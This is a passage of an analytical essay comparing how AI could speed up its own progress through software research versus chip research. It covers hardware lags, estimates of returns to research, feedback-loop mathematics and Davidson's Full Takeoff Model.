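The result depends on how fast the stock of chips grows. If the company had bought only $10 million of new chips, the average gain after a year would have been less than 4%. Growth is unusually fast at present, and Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025. At that rate, it doubles in under 8 months, compared with the 12 months that Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill assumed. The investment boom therefore shortens the hardware lag, and a slump would lengthen it.

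Old chips stay in use alongside new ones. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reports that by January 2026, Nvidia's B300 chip brought in most of the company's AI revenue, while the older H100's share had dropped below 10%. Yet according to VectorShift's summary of Nvidia's November 2025 earnings call, all the installed chips were fully used, including the Ampere generation from 2020. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) says that a leading chip is typically used to train frontier models until 3.9 years after its release.

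A laboratory can avoid part of this delay by giving its newest chips to its AI researchers and using the older ones to serve customers. The researchers' delay is then shorter than the average across the whole stock of chips.

The comparison also makes software look better than it should, because software improvements can spread less widely than hardware ones. The top AI laboratories use only part of the world's AI computing power, so an improvement that one of them keeps secret reaches a fraction of the world's chips, while a better chip is available to every company that can afford it. Some software improvements also don't carry over to every chip, since code written for one type may need rewriting for another.

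FLOP per dollar can also miss improvements that matter to AI agents, which depend on fast memory and communication between chips as well as raw calculation. Epoch AI reports in *AI chips* that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. If AI agents do more of the research, the hardware loop may be stronger than a count of operations implies.

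### What the two loops cost

Chip research costs much less than the chips themselves. In the three months to 25 October 2026, Nvidia's revenue was $115.8 billion, including $107.6 billion from data centres. Its operating expenses, which cover research, sales and administration, were $9.2 billion, so research cost less than 8% of revenue.

The larger sums go into production and installation. Epoch AI estimates that producing the chips of Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon cost about $53 billion in 2025, not counting the data centres that house them. It also estimates that the Anthropic-Amazon data centre in New Carlisle, one of the largest for AI, cost about $35 billion. That data centre has the computing power of roughly 700,000 H100 chips, so it cost about $50,000 per H100 equivalent. TSMC invested about $41 billion in factories and equipment in 2025, to make chips for phones and computers as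 well as AI. These figures overlap, because the price of a data centre includes its chips and the price of a chip helps to pay for the factory.

For software, the main costs are researchers and the computing power for their experiments. Once an improvement works, using it on another thousand chips costs almost nothing. A better pre-training method needs a new training run, but a laboratory that was already about to train a new model pays little extra.

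The same reasoning applies to chips, and it weakens the argument that the hardware loop is too expensive to matter. If companies were going to spend $107.6 billion a quarter on Nvidia's data-centre products anyway, a design that gives them 1% more computation per dollar is worth over $1 billion a quarter to them. The only extra cost is the research and any factory changes the design requires. The need for capital holds back the hardware loop only if buyers stop expanding their stock of chips or a new design needs expensive new factories.

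### Memory, packaging and power

A company that wants more of a new chip may be unable to get it at any reasonable price. High-bandwidth memory, the fast memory inside an AI chip's package, was perhaps the tightest constraint in late 2025, according to Epoch AI. Advanced packaging, which joins the memory to the processor, was also scarce. According to Epoch AI's data on supply constraints, the four designers used more than 90% of the world's supply of both in 2025, but only about 12% of the most advanced logic, the silicon that does the calculations.

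The difference matters because AI companies can get more logic by outbidding the makers of phones and other devices. They can't do that with memory and packaging when they already take nearly all of it, so suppliers have to add capacity. Nvidia is paying to secure its share. Its supply commitments rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in one quarter, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). That $390 billion would cover more than three years of Nvidia's production costs at October's level.

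A shortage can make research into better chip designs more valuable, provided the designs do more calculation with the same amount of the scarce part. Suppose memory limits how many chips companies can make. A chip that does 40% more calculation with the same amount of memory raises the total computing power produced by 40%. If the chip also needs 40% more memory, companies can make only about 71 chips for every 100 they made before, and the total doesn't rise.

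Power works similarly. A chip draws about 1,000 watts at full load, so a data centre that has reached the limit of its electricity supply can add new chips only by removing old ones. A new chip helps only if it does more calculation per watt. Epoch AI finds that energy efficiency and performance per dollar have improved at about the same rate, and that Nvidia's B200 from 2024 does roughly three times as much calculation per watt as its A100 from 2020. Replacing A100s with B200s would therefore roughly triple the computation from the same electricity, but it would mean discarding chips that still work.

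Recent growth in computing power has come more from making more chips than from making better ones. The total computing power of the Google TPUs shipped by Broadcom, which helps produce them, doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026. The number of chips rose by about 65%, and the average chip became about 21% more powerful as customers moved to newer models. On a logarithmic scale, where these two contributions add up to the total, the larger number of chips accounts for nearly three-quarters of the increase.

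### Who pays and who gains

When an AI laboratory pays for research that improves its own software, its models become better or cheaper to run, and rivals gain nothing until they copy the improvement or find it themselves. This gives the laboratory a strong reason to assign its AI researchers to software first.

In hardware, costs and benefits fall on different companies. Nvidia, TSMC, ASML and the memory makers pay for the research. Cloud companies buy most of the chips, and five of them (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held about 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Laboratories such as OpenAI mostly rent computing power. As of June 2026, the five companies' capital spending was on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, so further growth may depend increasingly on borrowing.

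Nvidia keeps a large share of the gains from better chips. Of every $100 in revenue in the October quarter, about $25 went on making its products and $8 on operating expenses, which left $67 in operating profit. If Nvidia sold at production cost, buyers would get about four times as much computation per dollar without any new research. If Nvidia raises the price when a better chip appears, FLOP per dollar rises by less than the engineering gain. Nvidia's share may be shrinking slightly, since the company expects its gross margin to fall from about 75% to 71–72%. But rising costs have led Nvidia to revise its prices, so buyers won't necessarily pay less.

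Google is an exception because it designs chips, runs data centres and trains AI models. It can use AI to improve a TPU and then run that AI on the TPU without paying another designer's profit margin, though it still depends on outside manufacturers. Other laboratories share the benefit of a better chip with their competitors. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill expect the same difference between countries, with rapid progress from software alone concentrating power among the owners of AI chips and algorithms, most likely in the United States, and progress that also relies on chip technology giving Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands a larger role.

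### What a lag does to a feedback loop

Ord calls the time for one trip round a feedback loop its generation time, a term from the study of populations and epidemics. It differs from the doubling time, which also depends on how much each trip adds:

doubling time = generation time / log₂(improvement factor per trip)

A large improvement can offset a long lag. A software loop that takes 3 months and improves AI by 10% each time doubles AI performance every 1.8 years. A hardware loop that takes 2 years would need to improve AI 2.1-fold each time to keep up.

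But Ord proves that growth can approach infinity within a finite time only if the generation times add up to a finite total, however many trips there are. Solomonoff's model, in which AI speeds up Moore's law, meets this condition because the first doubling takes 2 years, the next takes 1 year, then 6 months and so on, for a total of 4 years. If there is a minimum generation time, growth cannot approach infinity within a finite time, no matter how much AI improves on each trip. If the gain per trip is also a fixed percentage, growth becomes exponential at best.

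The result shows which kind of progress needs shorter lags, even though nobody expects infinite growth. Ord thinks AI growth could accelerate while automation brings the generation time down from human to machine speed, and then settle at a faster exponential rate. Software generation times have more room to fall, because much of a hardware generation is physical work that faster thinking doesn't shorten. But the very shortest software loops may add little. An agent can rewrite its own instructions in seconds, yet Ord expects the gains to run out quickly if the underlying model stays the same.

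Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, separates the strength of a loop from its speed. Strength depends on a recursive reproduction number:

R = χ · a / σ

Here a is the rate at which better AI raises the productivity of later research, χ (chi) is the fraction of that benefit that survives testing, training and deployment, and σ is the rate at which progress makes further research harder. A small improvement leads to a larger one in the next round if R is above 1, and its effect fades if R is below 1.

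If each doubling of a technology multiplies research input by 2^s, the research equation gives R = s · r, where r is the returns to research. With full automation and a fixed stock of chips, s is 1 and the condition becomes r > 1, as before. Under partial automation, s is lower because people still do some of the tasks. A field with r = 5 passes the threshold when s exceeds 0.2, but a field with r = 1.25 does so only when s exceeds 0.8.

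The lag doesn't appear in the formula for R, so a slow loop can sustain itself while a fast one fades. What the lag limits is the speed of growth. Let d be the rate at which progress makes research harder (Burtsev's σ times the speed of progress), and τ (tau) the lag. A small initial gain then grows at a rate g that satisfies

g + d = d · R · e^(−gτ)

However fast research becomes, g can't exceed ln(R)/τ. With R = 1.5, the equation gives these times for an initial gain to double:

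| Research productivity lost each year as ideas get harder to find | Lag of 3 months | Lag of 2 years |
|---|---|---|
| 18% (d = 0.2) | 7.4 years | 10.8 years |
| 63% (d = 1) | 1.9 years | 5.0 years |
| 99% (d = 5) | 9 months | 3.8 years |
| Limit for extremely fast research | 5 months | 3.4 years |

A lag eight times as long makes growth eight times as slow only when research is so fast that the lag takes up nearly all of the doubling time. When research advances slowly, the research itself takes up most of that time, and the longer lag lengthens the doubling time by less than half. Long lags therefore handicap a self-sustaining hardware loop less at today's pace than they would after full automation.

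But the formula describes growth over many rounds, and partial automation may not last that long. If it lasts only two or three years, chips designed with AI's help at the start will reach AI researchers near the end, while software could go through several rounds. How soon an improvement first helps can therefore matter more for the early boost than the eventual growth rate.

The true value of R is also unknown. Burtsev assumes a six-month lag and, because no one has directly measured the strength of feedback, chooses values that illustrate different outcomes. In one scenario, R stays below 1 throughout, but feedback still shortens the time to human-level AI from 24 years to about 21.

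Burtsev also shows that several AI developers can be self-sustaining as a group even when none is self-sustaining alone. The same mathematics applies to the software and hardware loops. If each loop had an R of 0.8 and raised the other's progress with a strength of 0.3, their combined R would be 1.1. Measuring each loop separately could therefore miss a self-sustaining process that runs through both.

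### Can AI shorten the lags?

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill argue that lags may shrink as AI speeds up technological progress. Companies would have reason to look first for chip designs that existing factories can make without refitting, and later for faster ways to build factories. The AMD project, which reportedly did a year of chip development in less than five months, suggests that AI can already shorten the design stage.

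Design is only one stage, though. If design takes 12 months, testing and starting production take another 12, and making enough chips to match the installed stock takes 8, the total is 32 months. Cutting design to 5 months would reduce the total to 25 months, or by 22%. AI could also shorten the other stages by finding errors in simulation, so that engineers need fewer batches of test chips, or by helping factories increase output. Wafers would still have to pass through hundreds of manufacturing steps, and suppliers would still have to deliver scarce memory.

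Software developers have a more direct method, which is to use any gain in training efficiency to shorten the next training run. Cutting a run from three months to one requires a threefold gain, which would take six months to a year at recent rates of three- to tenfold a year. The resulting model would be less capable than one from a full-length run. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, think such workarounds could allow very rapid progress despite the time needed to train a model from scratch. Chan and colleagues mention another workaround, repeatedly post-training the same model, but consider it unclear how far these methods can go.

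In these examples, AI saves 7 months in hardware and 2 in software, but it shortens the software lag by two-thirds and the hardware lag by less than a quarter. AI could therefore speed up both loops while widening software's lead in the number of rounds completed.

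## How much progress does extra research effort buy in software and in hardware?

Software can go through more rounds of improvement than hardware in the same time, but the strength of a loop also depends on how much each round adds. Software improves several times faster than chips, so the same percentage speedup adds more growth in software. But chips seem to have higher returns to research (r).

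### How fast each technology improves

For hardware, Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar* covers 24 types of AI chip sold between 2023 and 2025. For each quarter, Epoch AI adds up the peak performance of all the chips sold and divides it by what buyers paid, in constant dollars. Performance per dollar improved by an average of 49% a year, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%. It rose about 6% a year until mid-2024, then nearly doubled each year as Nvidia's Blackwell generation took over the market. A longer comparison still supports the average. Nvidia's GB300 gives about 37 times as much performance per dollar as its P100 did in 2016, or roughly 49% more each year.

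Some of the improvement in chips' average performance per dollar may not come from research. Google's TPU v6e offers about 2.6 times the performance per dollar of the average chip bought in late 2025, partly because Epoch AI prices it at what Google pays its manufacturing partner, without a designer's profit margin. A shift in spending from Nvidia's chips to Google's would raise the average even if neither company improved its chips.

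Software progress has to be estimated without price data. In 2024, Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* compared 231 models and found that the training compute needed for a given performance halved every 8 months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. That estimate covers only pre-training. Chan and colleagues use a more recent halving time of 4.5 months. Anson Ho's best guess for Epoch AI is a tenfold improvement each year, which also includes post-training but is a personal judgement.

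These figures are easier to compare as continuous growth rates. A continuous rate is the natural logarithm of the yearly improvement factor, so a technology that improves 2.72-fold in a year grows at a continuous rate of 100%.

| Estimate | Yearly factor | Continuous rate |
|---|---|---|
| Software, Epoch AI (2024) | 2.8 (1.8 to 5.3) | 104% |
| Software, rate used by Chan and colleagues | 6.3 | 185% |
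| Software, Ho's best guess (2026) | 10 (2 to 50) | 230% |
| Chips, Epoch AI (2026) | 1.49 (1.36 to 1.66) | 40% |

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues use continuous growth rates of 110% a year for software and 37% for hardware in their growth model, equivalent to multiplying by 3.0 and 1.45 each year. Their hardware figure is close to Epoch AI's latest one, while their software figure is near the low end of recent estimates.

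If AI makes both software and hardware research progress 20% faster, then at the growth model's rates, software growth rises from 110% to 132% and hardware growth from 37% to about 44%. After a year, the software speedup adds 25% to effective compute and the hardware speedup adds 8%, before accounting for the time it takes to make and install chips. Hardware research would have to speed up by 60% to add as much as the 20% software speedup.

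The threefold advantage is the ratio of the two starting rates, so it is only as reliable as they are. With Ho's best guess and Epoch AI's chip figure, it rises to almost sixfold. At the bottom of Ho's interval, where software efficiency only doubles each year, the advantage is 1.7-fold. The wide interval is justified because the error bars on published estimates run from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. One of Ho's papers relied on the assumption that every laboratory had equally good software at any given date. Parker Whitfill has argued that the true growth rate could be as little as a ninth of that paper's estimate.

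### Estimating the returns to chip research

Leading AI companies have doubled or tripled their staff each year, and a field that expands this quickly can make rapid progress even if its returns to research are low. Economists correct for this by estimating r as the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research input, a method that works when progress is steady. Some papers define r using cumulative research input, the total effort since the field began, instead of the effort in a given year. Under steady exponential growth, both measures of input grow at the same percentage rate, so either definition gives the same r.

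The usual estimate of r for hardware comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020), which studied the semiconductor industry from 1971 to 2014. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years, a continuous growth rate of 35% a year. Research input grew about 18-fold over the period, or 7% a year. Dividing 35 by 7 gives an r of 5.

The measure of research input is the total research spending of semiconductor companies divided by the wages of highly educated workers, which gives the number of researchers the money could have hired. But much of the money went on other things, so the measure includes growth in equipment as well as labour, as Chan and colleagues point out.

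Transistor counts are also not the same as FLOP per dollar. Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy looked at FLOP per dollar directly and suggested a similar value of about 5 for recent years, according to Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*

The hardware estimate is sensitive to small departures from steady progress. If the growth rate of chip technology had been falling by 2% a year, for example from 35% one year to 34.3% the next, research input would have been growing slightly too slowly to offset the increasing difficulty of finding ideas. With λ equal to 1, the research equation gives an r of about 4 in this case.

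The transistor data end before research spending on AI chips reached its present level. If research input for AI chips now grew by 20% a year, dividing Epoch AI's 40% by 20% would give an r of only 2. That estimate would probably be too low, because a sudden increase in research takes time to improve chips, and some of the benefits would not have appeared yet. But the example shows why an average over four decades may be a poor guide to the returns on chip research today.

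### Estimating the returns to software research

Researchers first estimated r for older kinds of software, where they had long records of both performance and effort. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill list the results of one such study, by Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), as 3.5 for problem-solving programs, 1.4 for the efficiency of training image-recognition models, 1.1 for linear programming (a standard method of optimisation) and 0.8 for computer chess. Only the image-recognition figure is about training AI models. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes this evidence as suggestive but not conclusive on whether software progress could accelerate without more chips.

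Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated r for three areas of AI research. Their central values range from 1.2 to 1.9. Chan and colleagues report 90% intervals of 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2. Two of these intervals extend well below 1, the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration after full automation, and all three lie below the hardware estimate of 5.

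Ho and Whitfill measured research input by counting the people who had published papers in each area. The count depends on how they defined each area. If vision researchers benefit from work on language models, for instance, counting only vision researchers misses some of the effort behind their progress. This biases r only if the missing effort grew at a different rate from the effort they counted. Company researchers who publish little could cause the same problem.

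The high estimate of λ suggests that the author counts miss something important. Averaged across the three areas, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01. A λ of 1.40 would mean that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, which is hard to believe because extra researchers usually duplicate some of each other's work. The data may be too noisy to separate λ from β. But λ would also come out too high if another input, such as computing power, grew alongside the number of authors. If total research input grew twice as fast as the number of authors, the true λ would be 0.70 and r would fall from about 1.4 to 0.7.

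### People, equipment and computing power

Published estimates of r are roughly three to four times as high for hardware as for software, but the hardware estimate counts spending on both people and equipment, while the software estimates count only people. AI can take over the thinking part of research long before it can supply machinery or chips, so the more relevant question for both feedback loops is how much progress extra thinking produces without extra equipment.

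Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill adjust the hardware figure by assuming that thinking makes up 60% of research inputs. Doubling the thinking while equipment stays fixed then multiplies total research input by 2^0.6, or about 1.5. That is 0.6 of a doubling, so r falls from 5 to 3. The adjusted r is proportional to the assumed share, so at 30% it would be 1.5.

A software estimate that covers all inputs has to include computing power. Cunningham and colleagues average the growth rates of the inputs, weighting each by its share of research spending. These weights are valid if companies divide their budgets sensibly between staff and chips. Staff numbers at leading laboratories have grown two- to threefold a year, and the world's stock of AI chips has grown 3.3-fold a year. Researchers' pay is about a third of the cost of developing a model. On these figures, research input grows at a continuous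 rate of about 110% a year.

If software efficiency triples each year, r is therefore about 1. Ho's tenfold rate gives 2.1, and Ho's full interval gives 0.6 to 3.6. Multiplying these values by labour's one-third share gives an estimate for labour alone, with computing power fixed, which is 0.3 at the threefold rate and 0.7 at the tenfold rate.

Better chips let a developer train a more capable model as well as run more copies of it, and Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill think that accounting for both effects might double r for hardware from 3 to 6. They then reduce it to about 4 because chip improvements are getting harder to find, and say that approaching physical limits could justify a further cut. For software, they cite Davidson and Houlden's estimate of 1.2 (range 0.4 to 3.6), which also accounts for capability gains and limited computing power.

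The first of these adjustments changes what r measures. Because the chips can train better models, each doubling of FLOP per dollar is more valuable to AI research, but chip research doesn't produce any more FLOP per dollar than before. A fair comparison must include this benefit for both software and hardware, or for neither.

| What the estimate includes | Hardware r | Software r |
|---|---|---|
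| Published estimates (spending for hardware, people for software) | 5 | 1.2 to 1.9 |
| All research inputs | 5 | 1 to 2.1 |
| Thinking alone, with other inputs fixed | 3 | 0.3 to 0.7 |
| Thinking alone, including gains in capability | 4 | 1.2 |

Hardware has the higher central estimate however research inputs are counted. Counting only thinking lowers the hardware figure, but the same adjustment lowers the software figure at least as much, because computing power is such a large part of software research. The size of hardware's lead is much less certain. The hardware estimate is two to five times the software estimate when all inputs count, and the top of Davidson and Houlden's range for software nearly reaches the hardware figure that counts only thinking.

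A higher r also doesn't cancel software's early advantage, because most of its benefit arrives only after many years.

### Gains that appear only at large scale

The software estimates face a more basic problem if some of the progress they measure came from larger training runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues), the MIT FutureTech study mentioned earlier, started with an estimate that algorithms became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023, then tried to identify the inventions responsible.

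The researchers first removed important innovations from a small model and measured how much efficiency it lost. Together, these innovations explained less than a tenfold gain. Using other published work, the researchers estimated that the innovations they hadn't tested added less than another tenfold. Small models had therefore become less than 100 times as efficient, which left a gain of at least 220-fold unexplained.

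Experiments to explain the gap used models trained with different amounts of computing power. Most of the missing gain came from two changes that become more valuable as training runs grow. One was the move from the LSTM to the transformer. The other was Chinchilla rebalancing, a better division of computing power between model size and training data. Other innovations helped small and large models about equally and contributed little to the total.

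According to Cunningham and colleagues' summary of the findings, pre-training efficiency improved about 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold at the frontier, which are continuous growth rates of 41% and 92%. Dividing these rates by the 110% growth in research input gives an r of about 0.4 at small scale and 0.8 at the frontier. An r estimated while training runs were growing quickly could therefore be twice what a laboratory with a fixed stock of chips would experience.

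Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the problem with an extreme case. Let A be the quality of algorithms and T the amount of training compute, and suppose that

capability = min(A, T) × T

With T fixed at 100, raising A from 10 to 100 increases capability from 1,000 to 10,000. Raising A further has no effect until the laboratory gets more computing power, whereas under the standard formula, A × T, capability would keep rising.

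The early boost from software also looks smaller at a fixed scale. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, a follow-up to the first study, puts algorithmic progress at about 1.6-fold a year when the amount of data and model size are held constant. That is a continuous rate of 47%, against 40% for chips. If AI made both kinds of research 20% faster, software would gain about 1.2 times as much growth as hardware, rather than three times. This comparison understates software progress because it leaves out better data and training methods that work at larger sizes.

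Past gains may also understate what researchers could do with fixed computing power. Laboratories knew their training runs would keep growing, so they had reason to look for methods that work best at large scale. If their supply of chips stopped growing, they could look for different methods. Cunningham and colleagues raise this possibility, but a history of rapid growth in computing power can't show how many such methods exist.

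Gains that depend on scale also strengthen the case for hardware, because better chips help make larger training runs affordable. Some of the benefit of better chips may therefore appear in the statistics as software progress. Hardware research is only partly responsible for the larger runs, though, since larger budgets have added more to training compute than better chips have.

### Post-training and better data

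Most estimates of r err in the other direction because they measure only pre-training, which leaves out improvements in post-training and in the tools that agents use. Those improvements could be large. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* includes a 2025 finding by Ho and Arden Berg that reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, were as big an advance as the transformer on some benchmarks.

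The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies risks from AI, published a much higher estimate in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). For models released from 2023 to 2025, it estimates that the training compute needed to match an existing capability fell 16- to 60-fold a year once post-training was included. A 16-fold annual fall is a continuous rate of 277%, so with research input growing at 110%, r would be 2.5.

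But catching up is easier than advancing the frontier. A developer can train a small model to imitate a stronger one, a method called distillation. Ho gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of BERT's capabilities with 3% of the training compute. A laboratory with the best model has no stronger one to copy, although it can distil its own large models into cheaper ones. Using the catch-up rate would therefore probably overestimate how fast a leading laboratory's software loop could run.

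Better data may also explain why software seems to improve so quickly. DeepSeek-V3 was released nearly six years after GPT-2. If software efficiency grew tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3's software would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2's, yet the two models have fairly similar designs. Ho thinks that carefully filtered and AI-generated training data account for much of the difference in efficiency.

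If so, the estimate of growth in research input needs correcting too. Companies pay outside firms to produce data and training exercises, and one supplier, Surge AI, had more than $1 billion in revenue in 2025. A count of published authors leaves out most of that effort. Including post-training and data would raise the measured growth of both efficiency and research input, so r would rise by less than if only efficiency growth were corrected, and it could fall.

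Estimates based on training efficiency may also be a poor measure of how much AI labour a laboratory gains. Inference efficiency, the efficiency of running finished models, is more relevant because it determines how many AI researchers a given stock of chips can support. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes an estimate that algorithmic gains improve inference efficiency about threefold a year, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. But a count of researchers ignores their quality. Chan and colleagues note that even a huge number of mediocre researchers may be unable to replace one genius. If so, more capable models would add more to research than efficiency figures imply.

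### How many researchers can work at once

Even an accurate estimate of r only describes how research responded to past growth in effort. AI could increase effort much faster, and Trammell argues that a field can make good use of only so many researchers at a time. In this model, effective research input is the smaller of the research effort available and the effort that current tools and methods of organisation can divide into useful parallel work. If AI quadruples the available effort but laboratories can coordinate only twice as much as before, progress speeds up as if effort had doubled.

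After that, progress depends on how quickly coordination improves. If coordination keeps pace with the growth of research effort, the standard forecast based on r still holds. If it improves more slowly than research effort but faster than the technology itself, progress still accelerates, but more slowly than forecast. If it supports only ordinary exponential growth, automation can raise the growth rate once without producing continued acceleration. A historical r above 1 would therefore no longer be enough to establish a self-sustaining software loop, although an r below 1 would still count against one.

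The way effort divides between researchers matters even if r is correct. Chan and colleagues calculate that, with full automation and Ho and Whitfill's average values, software progress would become ten times as fast in about 17 months. The time is this short largely because λ is high, at 1.40. With a λ of 0.5 and the same r of about 1.4, the same method gives about 44 months.

Two things limit how much parallel work can speed up software research. Each training run contains steps that must wait for earlier ones, so a laboratory with more chips can run more experiments at once but can't finish each one sooner. Researchers also have to learn from each other's results and avoid repeating each other's work. AI agents have some advantages in coordinating, because new copies start with the same knowledge and can share code and experiment logs instantly. But identical copies also tend to have the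 same ideas. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr.

These limits matter most after full automation. Software will probably reach them first because its research input is growing much faster. The limit may be lower in hardware, though. Engineers can test many circuit designs at once in a simulator, but each batch of real test chips takes months to make, and the next design may depend on the result.

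Trammell proposes measuring the limit on parallel research in software by giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and seeing how much they achieve in a fixed time. This would separate the inefficiency of working in parallel from the growing difficulty of finding ideas, two effects that are combined in historical data. A similar test would be possible in circuit design wherever results can be checked in a simulator, but we would learn little from it about manufacturing research.

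## What do timeline models say about the two loops?

A timeline model forecasts when AI will be able to do a given share of human work. It can also compare the software and hardware loops, because it combines automation, lags and returns to research in one simulation. But the comparison works only if the simulation allows better AI to lead to better chips.

Of five models published between 2023 and early 2026, two include hardware research. The other three use an outside forecast of computing power or hold it constant, so AI never improves chips in those models. If one of those three attributes most of AI's progress to software, its builders assumed, rather than derived, that the software loop dominates the hardware loop.

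### One step of the Full Takeoff Model

Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy introduced the Full Takeoff Model, in which AI gradually takes over tasks in software research, hardware research and the wider economy. The share of tasks AI can do depends on the effective compute of the largest training run. Davidson's best guess is that, with 2020 algorithms, a training run of 10^32 FLOP would produce AI that can do 20% of thinking tasks, and one of 10^36 FLOP would produce AI that can do all of them. In the model's code, the requirement for half of the tasks is about 5 × 10^33 FLOP.

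At each time step, the model multiplies software efficiency, FLOP per dollar and spending to find the size of the largest training run. If the result is 5 × 10^33 effective FLOP, AI can do half of the thinking tasks in the economy and slightly more than half of those in the two research fields. This at least doubles research input in each field, and can raise it as much as eightfold if AI effort is abundant. Larger budgets multiply this effect, so if investment has already doubled hardware research input and automation doubles it again, the total is four times the original level.

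The simulation then calculates how much this research improves software and FLOP per dollar, with a penalty for having many researchers work at once. Spending on training also rises, partly because AI makes the economy grow faster. For example, if economic growth increases from 3% to 7% a year, growth in the training budget increases by 4 percentage points. The new values for software, FLOP per dollar and spending produce a larger training run in the next step, and AI can do more tasks.

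Hardware progress takes longer than software progress to have an effect. Davidson's model includes a delay between chip research and new chips, since manufacturers sometimes have to upgrade or build factories, but no equivalent delay for software. It also tracks the stock of chips separately from each year's production.

It also leaves out the time organisations need to start using AI. Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* counts AI as able to do a task if organisations could profitably put it to work within a year, whether or not they have done so. He expects this omission to matter less in AI research and chip production than elsewhere, because work that customers never see faces fewer regulations and less distrust.

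### Why the two loops run almost level

Davidson gives hardware much higher returns to research, but software starts with faster growth in research input. Growth in both fields increases once investors respond to AI's economic potential. In the best-guess scenario, this happens when AI can do 6% of tasks.

| | Hardware | Software |
|---|---|---|
| Doublings of efficiency for each doubling of cumulative research spending | 5 | 1.25 |
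| Yearly growth in research input before investors respond | 4–5% | about 20% |
| Yearly growth in research input afterwards | 17% | 25% |
| Yearly growth in efficiency that this would eventually support | 85% | 31% |

Before investors respond, the two differences cancel out. Five times 5% and 1.25 times 20% both equal 25%, so both technologies double about every 2.8 years.

Afterwards, hardware has the greater potential but takes a long time to reach it, because returns depend on cumulative spending and a few years of larger budgets add only gradually to decades of earlier research. If annual growth in hardware spending rises from 5% to 17%, cumulative spending takes about eight years to grow faster than 10% a year. Even so, in a simple calculation that leaves out AI and the chip delay, hardware grows faster than software after about two years.

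Davidson ran 10,000 simulations with different assumptions. The median doubling times, in years, were:

| Time before AI can do all thinking tasks | FLOP per dollar | Software |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 3.1 | 2.9 |
| 5 years | 2.7 | 2.4 |
| 2 years | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 1 year | 0.3 | 0.2 |

The model doesn't show software dominating early. Between ten years and two years before full automation, hardware progress becomes 2.6 times as fast and software progress 2.4 times as fast. Software is ahead in the final year, but the doubling times are then so short that rounding could account for much of the gap.

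The table has two limitations as a comparison of the loops. Davidson calculated each median separately, so the hardware and software figures in a row may come from different simulations. We therefore can't tell how often software led within a single simulation. The FLOP per dollar figures are for chips on sale at the time, and the average chip in use improves later.

In Davidson's forecast, most of the growth in effective compute just after investors respond comes from using a larger share of the world's AI chips for the largest training run, rather than from either loop. This share triples each year until it reaches a limit, which adds about half an order of magnitude a year to effective compute. Software and chips together initially add about a quarter of an order of magnitude a year. AI's contribution to research and the economy becomes important later. In the best-guess scenario, it cuts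 the time between AI that can do 20% of tasks and AI that can do them all from about 12 years to 5.

### What current rates would change

Davidson assumed that software efficiency had been doubling every 2.5 years. Most measurements at the time suggested one to two years, but he followed an earlier report in assuming slower progress for the algorithms that would lead to human-level AI. He estimated that a faster rate would bring full automation forward by two to five years.

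Davidson's assumption that software and hardware improve at almost the same rate is now out of date. On recent estimates, software efficiency doubles every 3.6 to 8 months. Chips have also improved faster than Davidson assumed, but FLOP per dollar still takes about 21 months to double. An updated simulation would therefore start with software improving roughly three to six times as fast as hardware. If AI then accelerated both kinds of research by the same percentage, software would provide most of the extra growth from the start.

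A shorter timeline would also favour software, because the delay before new chips arrive would take up a larger share of the time before full automation. In a brief comparison with older models, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) reports that the Full Takeoff Model originally predicted full automation in 2040, but that newer data moves its median to the late 2020s or early 2030s.

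However, faster software progress doesn't necessarily mean a stronger loop in the sense of higher returns to research. Estimates of software's returns that account for the rapid growth of AI laboratories range from about 1 to 2.1, not far from Davidson's 1.25. Updating the model would therefore give software a larger early boost, but hardware would still have the higher returns.

### What the results are sensitive to

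Davidson also tested how the speed of the transition changes when one assumption at a time moves from a cautious value to an aggressive one. He ranked the most important as follows:

1. The effective compute needed to train AI that can do all thinking tasks
2. The gap between that requirement and the one for 20% of tasks
3. The penalty for doing research in parallel
4. The returns to software research
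5. How much easier it is to automate AI and chip research than other work
6. How far the remaining human tasks hold back research
7. How far extra thinking time can make up for a smaller training run

The list includes returns to software research but not returns to hardware research. The ranking depends on how uncertain each value is as well as on its influence, so this difference doesn't necessarily mean that the software loop matters more. According to Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a later model, Davidson's range for hardware returns was only about 4.3 to 7.1, and a narrow range limits how much a value can change the results.

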